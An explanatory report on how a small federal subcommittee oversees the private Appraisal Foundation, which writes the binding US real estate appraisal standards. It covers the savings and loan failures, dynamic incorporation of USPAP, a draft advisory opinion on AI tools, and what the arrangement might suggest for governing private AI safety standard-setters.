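# The Appraisal Subcommittee and the Appraisal Foundation: Government Oversight of a Private Standard-Setter, and Whether It Could Work for AI Safety Standards

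## What are the two appraisal bodies, and what do they have to do with AI?

The Appraisal Foundation ("the Foundation") is a private non-profit organisation whose boards write the standards that real estate appraisers in the United States must follow and set the minimum qualifications they need. The Appraisal Subcommittee ("the Subcommittee") is a small federal body that oversees the state agencies that license appraisers and is required by law to monitor the Foundation. Both got their present roles from Title XI of the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989, a banking law that Congress passed after hundreds of savings institutions had failed. People who want safety standards for advanced AI now face the same question Congress did, of who should oversee private experts if they write the rules.

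### Appraisals and the savings and loan failures

An appraisal is a trained person's written opinion of what a property is worth. A bank that lends against a building wants one because it can take and sell the building if the borrower stops paying. The sale will repay the loan only if the building is worth roughly what the bank believed when it lent the money.

Arriving at the figure takes judgement, and two honest appraisers can differ. Hsing (1994) summarised the process in *Bank and Thrift Regulation*, testimony for the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. Under the profession's standard in the early 1990s, the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice (USPAP), appraisers were to consider three routes to a value: what the building would cost to put up, what comparable properties had sold for, and what income the property could earn. Hsing added that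 they also had to weigh land-use rules, economic demand and neighbourhood trends. LaWare (1992), a governor of the Federal Reserve, told a House subcommittee that the process was "not an exact science" and that dubious assumptions could exaggerate values in both booms and slumps.

That leaves room for pressure on the appraiser. A borrower who wants a larger loan gains from a high appraisal, and so does a broker who is paid when the sale closes. But the appraiser's fee does not depend on the price or on whether the sale goes through. For this reason, *Modernizing Appraisals* (Bunton, 2016), testimony by the Foundation's president, calls appraisers the only independent voice in a real estate transaction.

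In the 1980s the lenders in trouble were mostly savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which take deposits and traditionally lend for home purchases. A federal fund insured each depositor for up to $100,000, so a thrift's bad loans could become the government's loss. GAO's *Thrift Failures* (1989) reviewed the regulators' files on 26 thrifts that had failed between January 1985 and September 1987. GAO chose these 26 from 284 failed or failing thrifts because they accounted for more than half of the insurance fund's estimated losses. Nearly all had moved from home mortgages into riskier business, such as financing the construction of offices, condominiums and shopping centres.

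The thrifts' regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, already required a written appraisal for every loan on real estate. The appraiser had to prepare it for the thrift and sign it before the thrift approved the loan. Examiners found breaches of these rules at 23 of the 26 thrifts. Some thrifts had no appraisal, or got one after they had made the loan. Others accepted appraisals that borrowers had ordered and that followed the borrowers' instructions. Officials told GAO that appraisals often showed only the "best case", assuming full buildings and top rents.

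One thrift lent more than $54 million to the buyer of an office complex based on an appraisal that the buyer had commissioned. The appraiser had not considered that tenants already held leases, or options to lease, on more than half of the space at half the market rate. The appraiser also had not considered that comparable buildings nearby were partly empty because developers had just built new ones.

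It is less clear how much of the disaster to blame on appraisers. GAO chose its sample for the size of the losses, so the figure of 23 in 26 can't be generalized to all thrifts. The same files showed signs of fraud or insider abuse at all 26 thrifts, and 24 of them had not properly checked whether borrowers could repay. Managers who ran thrifts this way had little use for an honest valuation, and a better appraiser might have lost the work. LaWare testified that banks' major losses had come from commercial property rather than houses. In 1991 banks wrote off 1.24 percent of commercial real estate loans, compared with 0.20 percent of loans on one- to four-family homes. During the regulatory fights of 1993, bankers argued that nobody had shown inadequate appraisals to be a significant factor in bank failures, though they were asking at the time for permission to order fewer appraisals.

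According to Hsing, a House committee concluded in 1986 that fraudulent appraisals had played a crucial role in the collapse of major financial institutions. Bunton put the eventual cost of the thrift failures to taxpayers at more than $120 billion.

### The private body came first

The Bank Board's rules applied to the thrifts, while the appraisers themselves had almost no binding rules to follow. Before the reforms, according to Bunton, anyone could call himself a real estate appraiser, only a handful of states regulated the occupation, and each professional association had its own rules on qualifications and practice. A lender could not assume that an appraiser had met any particular test or followed any particular method.

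The appraisal associations acted before Congress did, although legislators had been hearing complaints about faulty and fraudulent appraisals since at least 1984. In 1986, according to the Appraisal Foundation's *Who We Are*, nine appraisal organisations from the United States and Canada formed a committee on uniform standards in response to the savings and loan crisis. In 1987, eight national appraisal organisations, by Bunton's count, founded the Foundation to carry USPAP forward as the generally accepted standard in the United States.

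Congress passed the statute two years later. Its stated purpose was to protect federal financial and public policy interests by requiring that appraisals for certain transactions be in writing, follow uniform standards, and come from people of proven competence under effective supervision. Congress relied on what the profession had just built instead of telling a federal agency to write those standards. At the hearing recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *The Real Estate Appraisal Industry* (2005), David Wood of GAO said that Title XI "recognized the work of two private organizations", meaning the Foundation's two boards. Senator Wayne Allard, who chaired the hearing, reminded the witnesses that the law was meant to protect federally insured lenders, and behind them taxpayers, not home buyers.

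USPAP was still being revised when the federal bank regulators drafted their appraisal rules, and they did not know whether the final version would satisfy the statute. So in 1990, as LaWare explained, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies adopted their own standards, which were substantially similar to those proposed for USPAP. By 1992, experience with the final version had reassured them, and they were considering dropping most of their own standards. Some appraisers had been treating the two sets as separate requirements, each needing its own analysis, and customers were bearing the cost.

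The Foundation had founders, trustees and a standard before any law mentioned it, and this still shapes its relationship with the government. Bunton opened his testimony with a list of things the Foundation is not, including "created by Congress". Congress gave the Foundation's work legal weight and assigned a federal body to monitor it, but did not design the organisation as it would have designed an agency.

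### Who writes, who licenses, who punishes, who watches

| Task | Who does it | Public or private |
|---|---|---|
| Write the appraisal standard, USPAP | Appraisal Standards Board of the Foundation | Private |
| Write the minimum qualifications for appraisers | Appraiser Qualifications Board of the Foundation | Private |
| Appoint and fund the two boards | Trustees of the Foundation | Private |
| License appraisers and punish those who break the standard | State agencies | Public, state |
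| Decide which loans need an appraisal, and examine lenders | Federal financial regulators | Public, federal |
| Monitor the states, the regulators' appraisal rules and the Foundation | Appraisal Subcommittee | Public, federal |

Each of the Foundation's two boards has five to nine members, who may serve for up to eight years. The trustees choose the members and name each chair for a year at a time, according to the Appraisal Foundation's *The Foundation Boards*. Before a board changes its text, it publishes a draft and considers public comments. Trustees need not be appraisers. The Foundation has invited any member of the public with an interest in valuation to apply, and has named fair housing advocates among the people it wanted. The Foundation gets its money from sales of USPAP, fees for courses and other activities, and a federal grant, according to the Appraisal Subcommittee's *What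 is the Appraisal Foundation?*.

The Foundation is not a trade association, though the profession has several. The best known to commercial appraisers is the Appraisal Institute; others serve rural appraisers, tax assessors or valuers of land for public works. None speaks for the whole profession, and Bunton reported a widely held belief that about 70 percent of licensed and certified appraisers belong to none. An association's code of ethics would therefore not cover most of the appraisers lenders rely on, whereas licensing does.

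The states, rather than the Foundation, license and discipline appraisers. Title XI distinguishes between certified appraisers, the senior grade, and licensed appraisers, the junior one. At first the Qualifications Board's minimum requirements applied only to certified appraisers, and states set their own for licensed appraisers. In 2010 Congress extended the board's authority to licensed appraisers and trainees through the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis. States investigate complaints and can refuse, suspend or revoke a licence. The Appraisal Subcommittee's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) counts 755 disciplinary actions against appraisers in 2025, compared with a ten-year average of 854. The national register held 89,618 credentials at the end of that year, which is more than the number of appraisers because some work in several states.

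A loan from a federally regulated bank or credit union is a "federally related transaction" if the regulators' rules require an appraiser for it. The lender must then use a licensed or certified appraiser who follows USPAP, a privately written set of standards that federal rules and state law require appraisers to follow. The regulators exempt loans below a dollar threshold. Bank examiners check whether lenders comply.

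The Subcommittee watches over all of this. It sits within the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, a body through which the federal bank regulators coordinate, and it has seven members, one from each of these agencies:

- the Federal Reserve
- the Department of Housing and Urban Development
- the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits
- the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau
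- the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions
- the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency
- the Federal Housing Finance Agency

The consumer bureau's seat was vacant at the end of 2025. The membership clause in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* requires every member to have demonstrated knowledge of the appraisal profession, and since 2010 at least one must hold an appraiser's licence, certificate or professional designation. In 2025 two alternates, from the housing finance agency and the housing department, held such a credential.

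Most of the Subcommittee's visible work concerns the states. Its staff visit each state's programme at least once every two years and grade it on a five-step scale from "Excellent" to "Poor". Of the 37 appraiser programmes they reviewed in 2025, 27 earned one of the top two grades. Appraisers ultimately pay for this supervision. In 2016, states had to collect $40 a year for each licensed or certified appraiser and pass it to the Subcommittee. The Subcommittee also makes grants to the states and the Foundation. Its 2025 grant to the Foundation was $300,000, for a study of the knowledge and skills an appraiser needs.

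The U.S. Code's *Appraisal Subcommittee of Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council* sets out the Subcommittee's duty towards the Foundation in one sentence: it shall "monitor and review the practices, procedures, activities, and organizational structure" of the Foundation. The Subcommittee must also monitor the appraisal requirements of the federal financial regulators, the agencies that supply most of its members. Bunton complained in 2016 that this put the staff in a difficult position, since they had to monitor the employers of their own board. He had a stake in the argument because he headed an organisation that the Subcommittee also monitors, but the membership list makes the awkwardness clear.

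### The AI terms, and why anyone compares the two fields

A *frontier model* is an AI model among the most capable of its time. An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, or of how safely it behaves. Testers might check whether a model gives useful help to someone trying to make a weapon, or whether it follows its instructions when it has the chance to evade them. Bank regulators use the same word for the informal valuation they accept in place of an appraisal on smaller loans. At one bank that Hsing's colleagues visited, this was a loan officer's assessment based only on the outside of the property.

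A *standard* is a written set of requirements for judging a piece of work, and a *standard-setter* is the body that writes it. USPAP covers how appraisers value a building and report the result, not how the building is constructed. An AI safety standard could similarly set out how testers run an evaluation and what they disclose. It could also specify which safeguards a model must have before release, which would be closer to a building code than to USPAP. The Foundation is only a standard-setter, whereas a *verifier* checks whether a particular developer has met a standard or a safety goal. In most proposals for *independent verification organisations*, private bodies do that checking under a government licence.

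The appraisal bodies are relevant to AI because AI companies are planning a private body to write safety standards for frontier models, while lawmakers debate who should oversee such bodies and the private verifiers that might work alongside them. Private standard-setting is attractive for much the same reason as in 1989, which is that the people who understand the work are mostly outside government and some have already started writing standards. Appraisal offers more than three decades of experience with one arrangement, in which the profession writes the standards, the states enforce them and a federal committee monitors the Foundation. One obvious difference is that associations of individual appraisers founded the Foundation, while the founders of an AI standards body would include some of the companies whose products the standards cover.

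## How does a privately written appraisal standard become binding?

A federal statute, the bank regulators' rules and state licensing laws together make USPAP binding. The federal statute and rules do not specify an edition, so any change the Foundation's Appraisal Standards Board makes to USPAP also changes the federal requirement.

### The federal rules

Section 3339 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, part of Title XI, requires each federal bank regulator to write rules for appraisals in federally related transactions. Those rules "shall require, at a minimum" that appraisals follow "generally accepted appraisal standards as evidenced by the appraisal standards promulgated by" the Foundation's Appraisal Standards Board. Since 2010, the rules have also had to make appraisals subject to review for compliance with USPAP.

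The words "at a minimum" make USPAP a floor. A regulator may require more of appraisers if it determines in writing that it needs the extra standards to carry out its duties, but it may not require less. It can reduce the number of loans that need an appraisal by raising the dollar threshold, though USPAP still applies in full above the threshold. To raise it, the regulator must find in writing that the change does not threaten the soundness of lenders, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau must agree that home buyers keep reasonable protection.

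One of the resulting rules is *Appraisals* (1990), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. As of July 2026, the rule requires appraisals to conform to USPAP and gives the Foundation's web address, but does not specify an edition or date. It exempts home loans of $400,000 or less, commercial property loans of $500,000 or less, and several other kinds of transaction.

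The OCC also requires appraisers to use its definition of market value and to account for partly leased buildings and leases on non-market terms. The appraisal behind the $54 million office loan that GAO described left out those facts. Banks that break the rule, and the appraisers they hire, can face cease-and-desist orders and civil money penalties. The other banking agencies' rules must also make USPAP the minimum standard, according to the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Appraisal and Evaluation Guidelines*.

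Lawyers call this *dynamic incorporation*, which means that a law adopts an outside text along with its future amendments, so private amendments change the law. It is unusual in federal regulation, where an agency that incorporates a private standard by reference usually has to name an edition, and a later edition binds nobody until the agency issues a new rule. But the bank regulators do not have to act for a change to USPAP to become binding.

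### The state laws

States apply the Qualifications Board's minimum requirements to appraisers. Section 3345 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code defines a certified appraiser as someone who has met the requirements of a state whose criteria "currently" meet the board's minimum. The candidate must also pass an examination equivalent to one that the board has issued or endorsed. Because of the word "currently", a state that doesn't update its criteria can fall below the minimum when the board raises it.

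Under section 3346, a state "may" establish a licensing agency, but Congress did not require it to. Lenders, however, need certified or licensed appraisers for federally related transactions, and section 3347 forbids federal agencies to recognise credentials from a state whose appraisal programme is inconsistent with Title XI. A state that set lower criteria would risk shutting its own appraisers out of that work.

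The meeting papers of the Nebraska Real Property Appraiser Board (2026) show that Nebraska was still changing its rules to match the Qualifications Board's new criteria two weeks before they took effect on 1 January 2026. On 18 December 2025, Nebraska's director reported that the state had held a public hearing on the rule changes and that the Attorney General's office was still reviewing them. Public officials therefore examined the change before it entered Nebraska's rules, but the Qualifications Board had already set the minimum they had to meet. The Appraisal Foundation's *Discussion and Exposure Drafts* announced that the Qualifications Board had adopted further changes on 19 November 2026, effective 1 July 2027, which gives the states a little over seven months.

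According to the State of Michigan, every state's licensing law requires appraisers to follow USPAP in federally related transactions and makes USPAP the basis for enforcement. If a state's law adopts USPAP as amended, new editions take effect at once. If it names a fixed edition, state officials must act before a new one takes effect.

The Virginia Real Estate Appraiser Board's *Real Estate Appraiser Board Rules and Regulations* (2026) requires licensees to comply with "the provisions of the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice" when they develop an appraisal, without naming an edition. The board restored this wording in an amendment effective 29 July 2026, using an exemption from Virginia's normal rule-making procedure for regulations that federal law requires and that do not differ materially from the federal requirement. An undated reference does not always include later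 editions of a standard, because courts in some states read it as fixed at the date of adoption to avoid giving lawmaking power to outsiders.

The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2026) records that the state's appraiser bureau amended one section of its rules "to align with updates" to USPAP, effective 1 July 2026. The latest edition of USPAP had taken effect two and a half years earlier. This alone does not show that California's rules are tied to a fixed edition, since a rule that follows USPAP automatically may still need rewording when USPAP's terms change. If a state did fix an old edition, its appraisers would have to satisfy both that edition and the current one in federally related transactions, because federal rules would still require the current one.

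### How the boards make a rule, and who must approve it

The Standards Board first publishes the proposed text as an *exposure draft* and invites comments, which it then discusses at a public meeting. If it makes substantial changes in response, it usually publishes another draft. Finally, it votes in public and sets an effective date.

The process can be slow. The Appraisal Standards Board's *2015 Summary of Actions* (2015) describes 19 months of work, four exposure drafts and four public meetings before the vote on the 2016–17 edition. The board said that every member had read every comment, and that it considered the quality of an argument rather than how many people made it. It dropped one change to the rule on oral reports because it had not underlined the new words in the fourth draft, and readers might have missed them. The 2024 edition went to a fifth draft, according to the board's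 *2024 Summary of Actions for 2024 USPAP* (2023). The board used to issue a new edition every year or two, but now does so only when it sees a need, and the 2024 edition is still current.

No public official has to approve the board's standards. Section 3339 refers to the standards the board has "promulgated" and includes no step for a regulator to accept or reject them. The Subcommittee can comment on a draft, but the board does not need its consent. According to The Appraisal Foundation, even its trustees, who appoint the board's members, cannot dictate the board's decisions. State officials approve their own regulations, but Virginia's exemption shows how little discretion federal law leaves them. The regulators can add requirements beyond USPAP and Congress can amend the statute, but neither has a routine way to stop a particular change to USPAP before it takes effect.

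Whether the Constitution allows this is a separate question. The public's procedural protection is the board's own practice of publishing drafts and answering comments. That practice looks serious, and the change dropped in 2015 suggests that the board follows it. But a commenter whose objection the board rejects has no official to appeal to before the rule takes effect.

### Advice on artificial intelligence

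The board also publishes Advisory Opinions, which give guidance on how USPAP applies in particular situations. It must release every proposed change to the standards for comment. This requirement does not cover Advisory Opinions, though The Appraisal Foundation's *FAQs* note that the board releases most of them for comment. Since 2024 the Foundation has printed the opinions in a separate manual instead of in USPAP.

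Proposed Advisory Opinion 41 covers the use of technology in appraisals, from spreadsheets to generative AI. The board published questions and answers on generative AI in January 2024 and held a public forum that September. It issued the first exposure draft on 2 January 2026, with comments due by 2 February, and scheduled a public meeting for 19 February. The March papers of the Nebraska Real Property Appraiser Board (2026) list a second draft, dated 12 March. The National Association of Realtors (NAR 2026) found potentially confusing language in the first draft and praised the second as clearer.

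The first draft opens with a statement that it "does not establish new standards or interpret existing standards". Its central point is that a tool's output is only information until an appraiser has evaluated it. The appraiser must know enough about the tool to judge whether its output is credible for the job, but need not understand the algorithm. The appraiser has to disclose the use of a tool in the report only if leaving it out would mislead the reader. Before entering a client's confidential information into an AI system, the appraiser must check that this does not breach USPAP's Ethics Rule.

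In practice, advice and binding text are harder to separate than that opening statement suggests. According to the draft, for example, work does not comply with USPAP if the appraiser relies on a tool's output without any analysis of their own. That is hard to read as anything but an interpretation of USPAP. A state investigator would probably find it persuasive because it comes from the board that wrote the standard, but would still have to show a breach of USPAP itself.

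It is unclear whether the board has adopted the opinion. Hogan (2026), chief appraiser at the valuation company Valligent, wrote in June in *Why Advisory Opinion 41 Matters to Real Estate Appraisers* that the board had recently adopted it and retired two older opinions on valuation software. But The Appraisal Foundation still listed it as a second draft, closed for comment, on a page that also carried news from 19 November. The page may be out of date. Adoption would make little difference to an appraiser's legal duties, because an adopted Advisory Opinion is still advice.

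### One rule, from the vote to the licence

USPAP's Record Keeping Rule illustrates the whole process. An appraiser must keep a *workfile* for each assignment, containing the evidence behind the valuation. On 6 February 2015, the Appraisal Standards Board voted to amend the rule, effective 1 January 2016. One amendment replaced "any" with "all" to make clear that the file must hold true copies of all written reports. Another clarified that the file could refer to information stored elsewhere.

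The rule as the board adopted it requires the workfile to exist before the appraiser issues any report. The file must contain the data, information and documentation needed to support the appraiser's conclusions, or references to their location. The appraiser must keep it for at least five years, or for two years after the end of any court case in which they testified about the assignment, whichever is later. The requirement to keep supporting data was still in force in 2026, when the draft of Advisory Opinion 41 quoted it.

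Suppose an appraiser in Virginia values a house for a $600,000 bank loan. One of the comparable houses has a garage and the appraised house does not, so the appraiser asks a generative AI tool how much to subtract for the garage. The appraiser uses the tool's figure and saves only the finished report. The borrower complains to the state.

The bank needed an appraisal that followed USPAP because the loan was above the OCC's threshold. The appraiser also had to follow USPAP under Virginia's regulation, which requires licensees to "abide by the Record Keeping Rule". The Virginia Real Estate Appraiser Board can demand the workfile and normally expects it within 10 days. In this case, the board would find no data, prompt or explanation of the figure in the workfile.

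Advisory Opinion 41 would help the state's board to judge the case. The draft suggests keeping the tool's output, the prompts and an account of how the appraiser relied on them. A report that already explains all this clearly enough may replace a separate record, which could give the appraiser a defence. But if the state disciplined the appraiser, the charge would be a breach of the Record Keeping Rule. Under USPAP, knowingly breaking that rule would also breach the Ethics Rule.

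The state could then suspend or revoke the licence, with consequences beyond that state. States report disciplinary actions to the Subcommittee's national registry, where other states can see them, and Virginia's regulation treats discipline in any other jurisdiction as a violation. A public body hears the complaint and imposes the penalty, but a private board voted on the wording of the rule the appraiser broke.

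### Paying to read the rules

The Foundation owns the copyright in USPAP and sells it for $35. The manual that contains the Advisory Opinions costs another $75. Appraisers must take a seven-hour USPAP update course, or an equivalent, every two calendar years, and the Foundation sells a printed bundle of materials for it for $145. The Appraisal Institute's *2026-27 7-Hour National USPAP® Continuing Education Course* lists the student manual, USPAP and the guidance manual among its materials. State regulators also buy USPAP publications. Nebraska's board spent $984 on office supplies in November 2025, most of it on USPAP reference manuals.

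Rohit Chopra objected to this arrangement while he was director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is represented on the Subcommittee. In *CFPB Director Rohit Chopra's Letter to the Appraisal Subcommittee*, he called the Foundation "essentially a lawmaking body" and complained that appraisers had to pay for the complete USPAP. Borrowers who suspect a bad appraisal also need to know what the appraiser should have done. Bisnow's *The Bible For Appraisers Is A Cash Cow For Its Creator* reported that the National Fair Housing Alliance had made a similar criticism in 2022. Four of USPAP's ten standards were free online, but readers had to click through a series of links to reach them.

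Those four cover the development, reporting and review of real estate appraisals, so the free text includes much of what a borrower would want. The Appraisal Foundation's *Does the Foundation receive direct federal funding through congressional appropriation?* says that Congress knew in 1989 that the Foundation sold USPAP. Congress gave it no appropriation, and it uses the sales revenue to carry out the duties Congress authorised. The Foundation's need for money does not explain why it should come from people who are trying to find out what the law requires of them.

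Courts have dealt with the same problem in other fields. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org*, three organisations that write technical standards sued a non-profit for posting standards that regulations had incorporated. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that posting them for non-commercial purposes was *fair use*, an exception to copyright that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The organisations kept their copyrights and could go on selling the standards.

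In an earlier decision, *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress* (2002), another federal appeals court went further, holding that once towns had enacted a model building code, anyone could copy it as the law of those towns. The court distinguished this from a law that merely refers to an outside standard. Since laws refer to USPAP without reprinting it, *Veeck* gives weaker support for free access to USPAP. In October 2024 a federal trial judge in Pennsylvania extended the fair-use reasoning to a business, UpCodes, which posts building codes online. The judge refused to order UpCodes to take down ASTM's standards while the case continued, and ASTM appealed.

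None of these cases concerned USPAP, where dynamic incorporation could make a difference. The Washington court doubted that free copies hurt sales, partly because regulations often incorporate old editions while professionals buy the new ones. The USPAP edition that binds appraisers is the one the Foundation is selling. A non-profit that posted it could argue especially strongly that it was informing people of the current law, but the Foundation would also have better evidence of lost sales. If free copies did replace those sales, someone else would have to pay for the boards.

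## What can the Subcommittee do to the Foundation, and what can it not do?

Under Title XI, the Subcommittee can monitor the Foundation's boards, hold hearings, decide how large a grant to offer and report to Congress, but it cannot order the Foundation to do anything. It has much more power over the states, because it can bar a state's appraisers from federally related transactions.

### The powers in the statute

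Section 3332(b) of title 12 of the U.S. Code requires the Subcommittee to monitor and review almost everything the Foundation does. The Subcommittee could examine how a board reached a vote, how the trustees choose board members or what the Foundation charges for USPAP. But the subsection does not require the Foundation to open its files, answer questions or correct anything the Subcommittee criticises.

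Section 3338 lets the Subcommittee make grants to the Foundation "in such amounts as it deems appropriate" to help pay the costs of the two boards, and sets no minimum. A grant can carry conditions on how the Foundation spends the money and accounts for it. Those conditions are the closest the Subcommittee comes to giving the Foundation a binding instruction, but the Foundation can avoid them by turning the grant down.

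Section 3335 allows the Subcommittee to hold hearings, take testimony, receive evidence and do research. Two members are enough for a hearing. The section does not mention subpoenas, which are legal orders to appear or to produce documents, so the Foundation's president could decline an invitation to testify. Refusing would look bad, and the Subcommittee could tell Congress, but Title XI provides no penalty.

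The same section has allowed the Subcommittee to make rules since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, on four subjects:

- temporary practice, meaning short-term work by an appraiser from another state
- the national registry
- information sharing
- enforcement

Before it makes a rule, the Subcommittee must set up an advisory committee that includes appraisers, lenders, consumer advocates, real estate agents and government agencies. A determined Subcommittee might try to use a rule on "information sharing" to demand the Foundation's internal papers. The Foundation could answer that Title XI covers information passing between the states and the registry, and enforcement against states, appraisers and lenders. The Foundation probably has the stronger argument, since the section does not mention the Foundation.

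The Subcommittee must report to Congress by 15 June each year. The report must include the results of all its audits of state agencies and any warnings it gave them, but on the Foundation it only has to describe how the Subcommittee carried out its duty to monitor. The report for 2025 did this in one page, mostly by listing the kinds of meetings the Subcommittee's staff attend and the comments they make. A report cannot compel the Foundation to change, but it does go to Congress, the only body that could change the Foundation's role in law.

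### The powers it lacks

The Subcommittee cannot approve, amend or veto a standard, although some federal agencies can approve the rules of other private rule-writers. Section 3336 requires public notice and comment for appraisal standards that Title XI requires someone to "prescribe", but this most naturally refers to the bank regulators' own rules, not USPAP.

The Subcommittee's closest thing to a veto is its power under section 3348 to waive any licensing or certification requirement in a state, or part of one, where a shortage of appraisers is causing significant delays. Its parent body, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, must agree, and the waiver ends when the Subcommittee finds that the delays have ended. A waiver could temporarily suspend the Qualifications Board's minimum requirements in that area, but it would not change them or affect USPAP.

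The federal financial regulators have a similar power after disasters. In April 2025, after wildfires made appraisals hard to get in Los Angeles County, four of them paused certain appraisal requirements there until January 2028. Officials can therefore temporarily suspend the private rules in a particular place, but they cannot decide what the rules contain.

The Subcommittee also cannot appoint or remove trustees. Title XI defines the Foundation as the non-profit corporation established under Illinois law on 30 November 1987, and does not regulate its internal governance. The trustees find their successors through their own nominating committee. According to Cause IQ's *Program areas at TAF*, a profile in a database of non-profits, they amended the bylaws after public comment to end direct appointments by outside organisations, with the changes continuing to take effect through 2024. The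 Subcommittee must review the Foundation's "organizational structure", but the trustees did not need its consent to change it.

The Subcommittee also cannot give the work to a competitor, because Congress specifically named the Foundation. If the Subcommittee lost confidence in the Foundation altogether, it would have to ask Congress to amend the statute.

Title XI gives the Subcommittee no say over the Foundation's budget and no power to fine it. Section 3349 of the statute does impose civil penalties on a bank that knowingly uses an unlicensed appraiser for a federally related transaction.

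### The 2021 monitoring policy

The Appraisal Subcommittee's *Policy on Monitoring and Reviewing the Appraisal Foundation* (2021) describes how Subcommittee staff monitor the Foundation. They take turns attending the public meetings of the trustees and the two boards as observers. They attend closed sessions, work sessions, conference calls and committee meetings only when needed. They ask for the papers and minutes of every meeting, including the private ones. They also send written comments on exposure drafts, and the executive director summarizes the staff's written comments for the Subcommittee each quarter.

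When Subcommittee staff write a memo to the Foundation about one of its meetings, they give the Foundation a week to comment on the draft. This alone is not much reason for suspicion, because auditors often let the people they audit check a draft for mistakes, and the Subcommittee gives states 60 days to answer its preliminary findings.

The policy is much looser on audits. The Subcommittee "may" hire a professional firm "periodically" to examine the Foundation under government auditing standards. The policy sets no interval, so years could pass between audits without a breach. It also provides no grades and no deadline for the Foundation to correct a fault. If an audit went badly, the Subcommittee could publish its criticism, offer a smaller grant or complain to Congress, but it could also do these things without an audit.

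The policy calls the Foundation a "vital partner" and aims for "constructive, ongoing communication". The Subcommittee chose this approach and can change it on its own. Without new powers from Congress, it could commission an audit every year and publish a grade, as it does for the states. It would still need the Foundation's cooperation to see anything not already public.

### The hold over the states

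Title XI also requires the Subcommittee to "monitor" the state agencies, but for them it specifies what the Subcommittee must check. Under section 3347, the Subcommittee must determine whether each agency has suitable policies, funding and staff, finishes investigations in a reasonable time, and disciplines appraisers appropriately. The section also allows it to sanction states that fall short.

The main tool is the compliance review. Staff spend three or four days in the state, if possible when its appraiser board is meeting. They check a sample of records in seven areas, from the state's laws and funding to its handling of complaints. After the state has had its 60 days to respond, staff recommend a grade and the Subcommittee or its delegate decides. The Appraisal Subcommittee completed 37 reviews of appraiser programmes in 2025, with these results:

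| Grade | Risk that the programme will fail | Programmes in 2025 | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Very low | 7 | Next review within two years |
| Good | Low | 20 | Next review within two years |
| Needs Improvement | Moderate | 8 | Two years, with extra monitoring |
| Not Satisfactory | Substantial | 2 | Next review within one year |
| Poor | High | 0 | Continuous monitoring, possible sanctions |

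New Hampshire and Puerto Rico received the two "Not Satisfactory" grades. Virginia, whose record-keeping rule would apply to the appraiser with the missing workfile, was among those graded "Needs Improvement".

The year's figures mix staff visits from 2024 and 2025. All ten lower grades came from 2024 visits, while all 22 visits from 2025 earned "Excellent" or "Good". State programmes may have improved, but disputed findings probably also take longer to settle, so some low grades from 2025 visits may not have appeared yet.

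Over a longer period, the grades have risen. In 2007 and 2008, only 9 of 57 reviews ended in one of the top two grades or the older equivalent, compared with 39 of 46 in 2017 and 2018. The comparison is rough because the Subcommittee changed its grading labels between those periods, and it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the reviews.

If a state receives a "Poor" grade, the Subcommittee may consider an interim sanction. If it does, it must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The state then has 15 business days to respond, and 45 to submit arguments or ask to present its case in person. The Subcommittee normally decides within 90 business days, and the state can challenge the decision in court. The Subcommittee can also remove an individual appraiser from the national registry for up to 90 days while the state decides what to do about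 them. It has no comparable power over the members of the Foundation's boards.

The Subcommittee's most severe sanction against a state is to stop recognising its licences and certificates, which would keep its appraisers out of federally related work. This would hurt borrowers and competent appraisers as well as the officials responsible, so it is hard to use. No appraiser programme has received the lowest grade since the reviews of 2011 and 2012. A legislature that is reluctant to pay for investigators still has good reason to care about its state's grade.

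These powers also support the Foundation's work, because the Subcommittee can use them to put strong pressure on states to follow the Foundation's rules. The Subcommittee can refuse to recognise a state's credentials if the state fails to "recognize and enforce" the standards under Title XI, which include USPAP. If a state rejected a new edition of USPAP because it thought the Foundation had made a bad change, the Subcommittee would have grounds to act against the state, even if the Subcommittee's members agreed with the objection. Title XI also tells the Subcommittee to encourage states to accept courses that the Qualifications Board has approved. However, the Subcommittee can do very little to make the Foundation write better rules.

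### Who pays, and how much a grant matters

The Subcommittee gets its money from fees and does not depend on an annual vote in Congress or on payments from the Foundation. Appraisers pay the $40 registry fee. Appraisal management companies, which arrange appraisals for lenders, pay $25 a year for each appraiser who did relevant work for them. The Treasury advanced the Subcommittee $5 million in 1989 to get it started, on condition that it repay the money by September 1998.

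The Subcommittee has plenty of money for its size. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it took in about $9.2 million, spent about $6.8 million, and had $38 million in reserves. Its 2026 budget projected $9.83 million in revenue and $8.44 million in expenses, and at that rate of spending the reserves would last about four and a half years. It was shorter on staff, with 15 employees, six vacancies and an acting executive director at the end of 2025.

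In 2025 the Subcommittee awarded states about $1.47 million in grants and the Foundation $300,000. Whether the Foundation would miss that sum depends on its other income. ProPublica's *Appraisal Foundation*, a collection of figures from the Foundation's tax filings, gives these totals:

| Year | Total revenue | Contributions | Contributions as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $4.32 million | $1,547,036 | 35.8% |
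| 2015 | $3.77 million | $642,579 | 17.0% |
| 2019 | $5.11 million | $576,210 | 11.3% |
| 2020 | $5.28 million | $116,816 | 2.2% |
| 2023 | $3.53 million | $121,824 | 3.5% |

On this tax form, "contributions" includes government grants as well as private gifts, so the figures do not show how much of each year's total was federal. If the Foundation reported its federal grant on that line, the grant was at most 3.5 percent of its revenue in 2023. Another 94 percent came from what the form calls programme services, which for the Foundation are mainly publications and courses.

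A $300,000 grant would have been 8.5 percent of the Foundation's revenue in 2023. It would have been 4.4 percent in 2024, when revenue nearly doubled to $6,834,947, according to Civic Intelligence, a site that compiles non-profits' filings. Much of the increase probably came from the 2024 edition of USPAP, which took effect that January. The Foundation's income rises and falls by much more than the grant.

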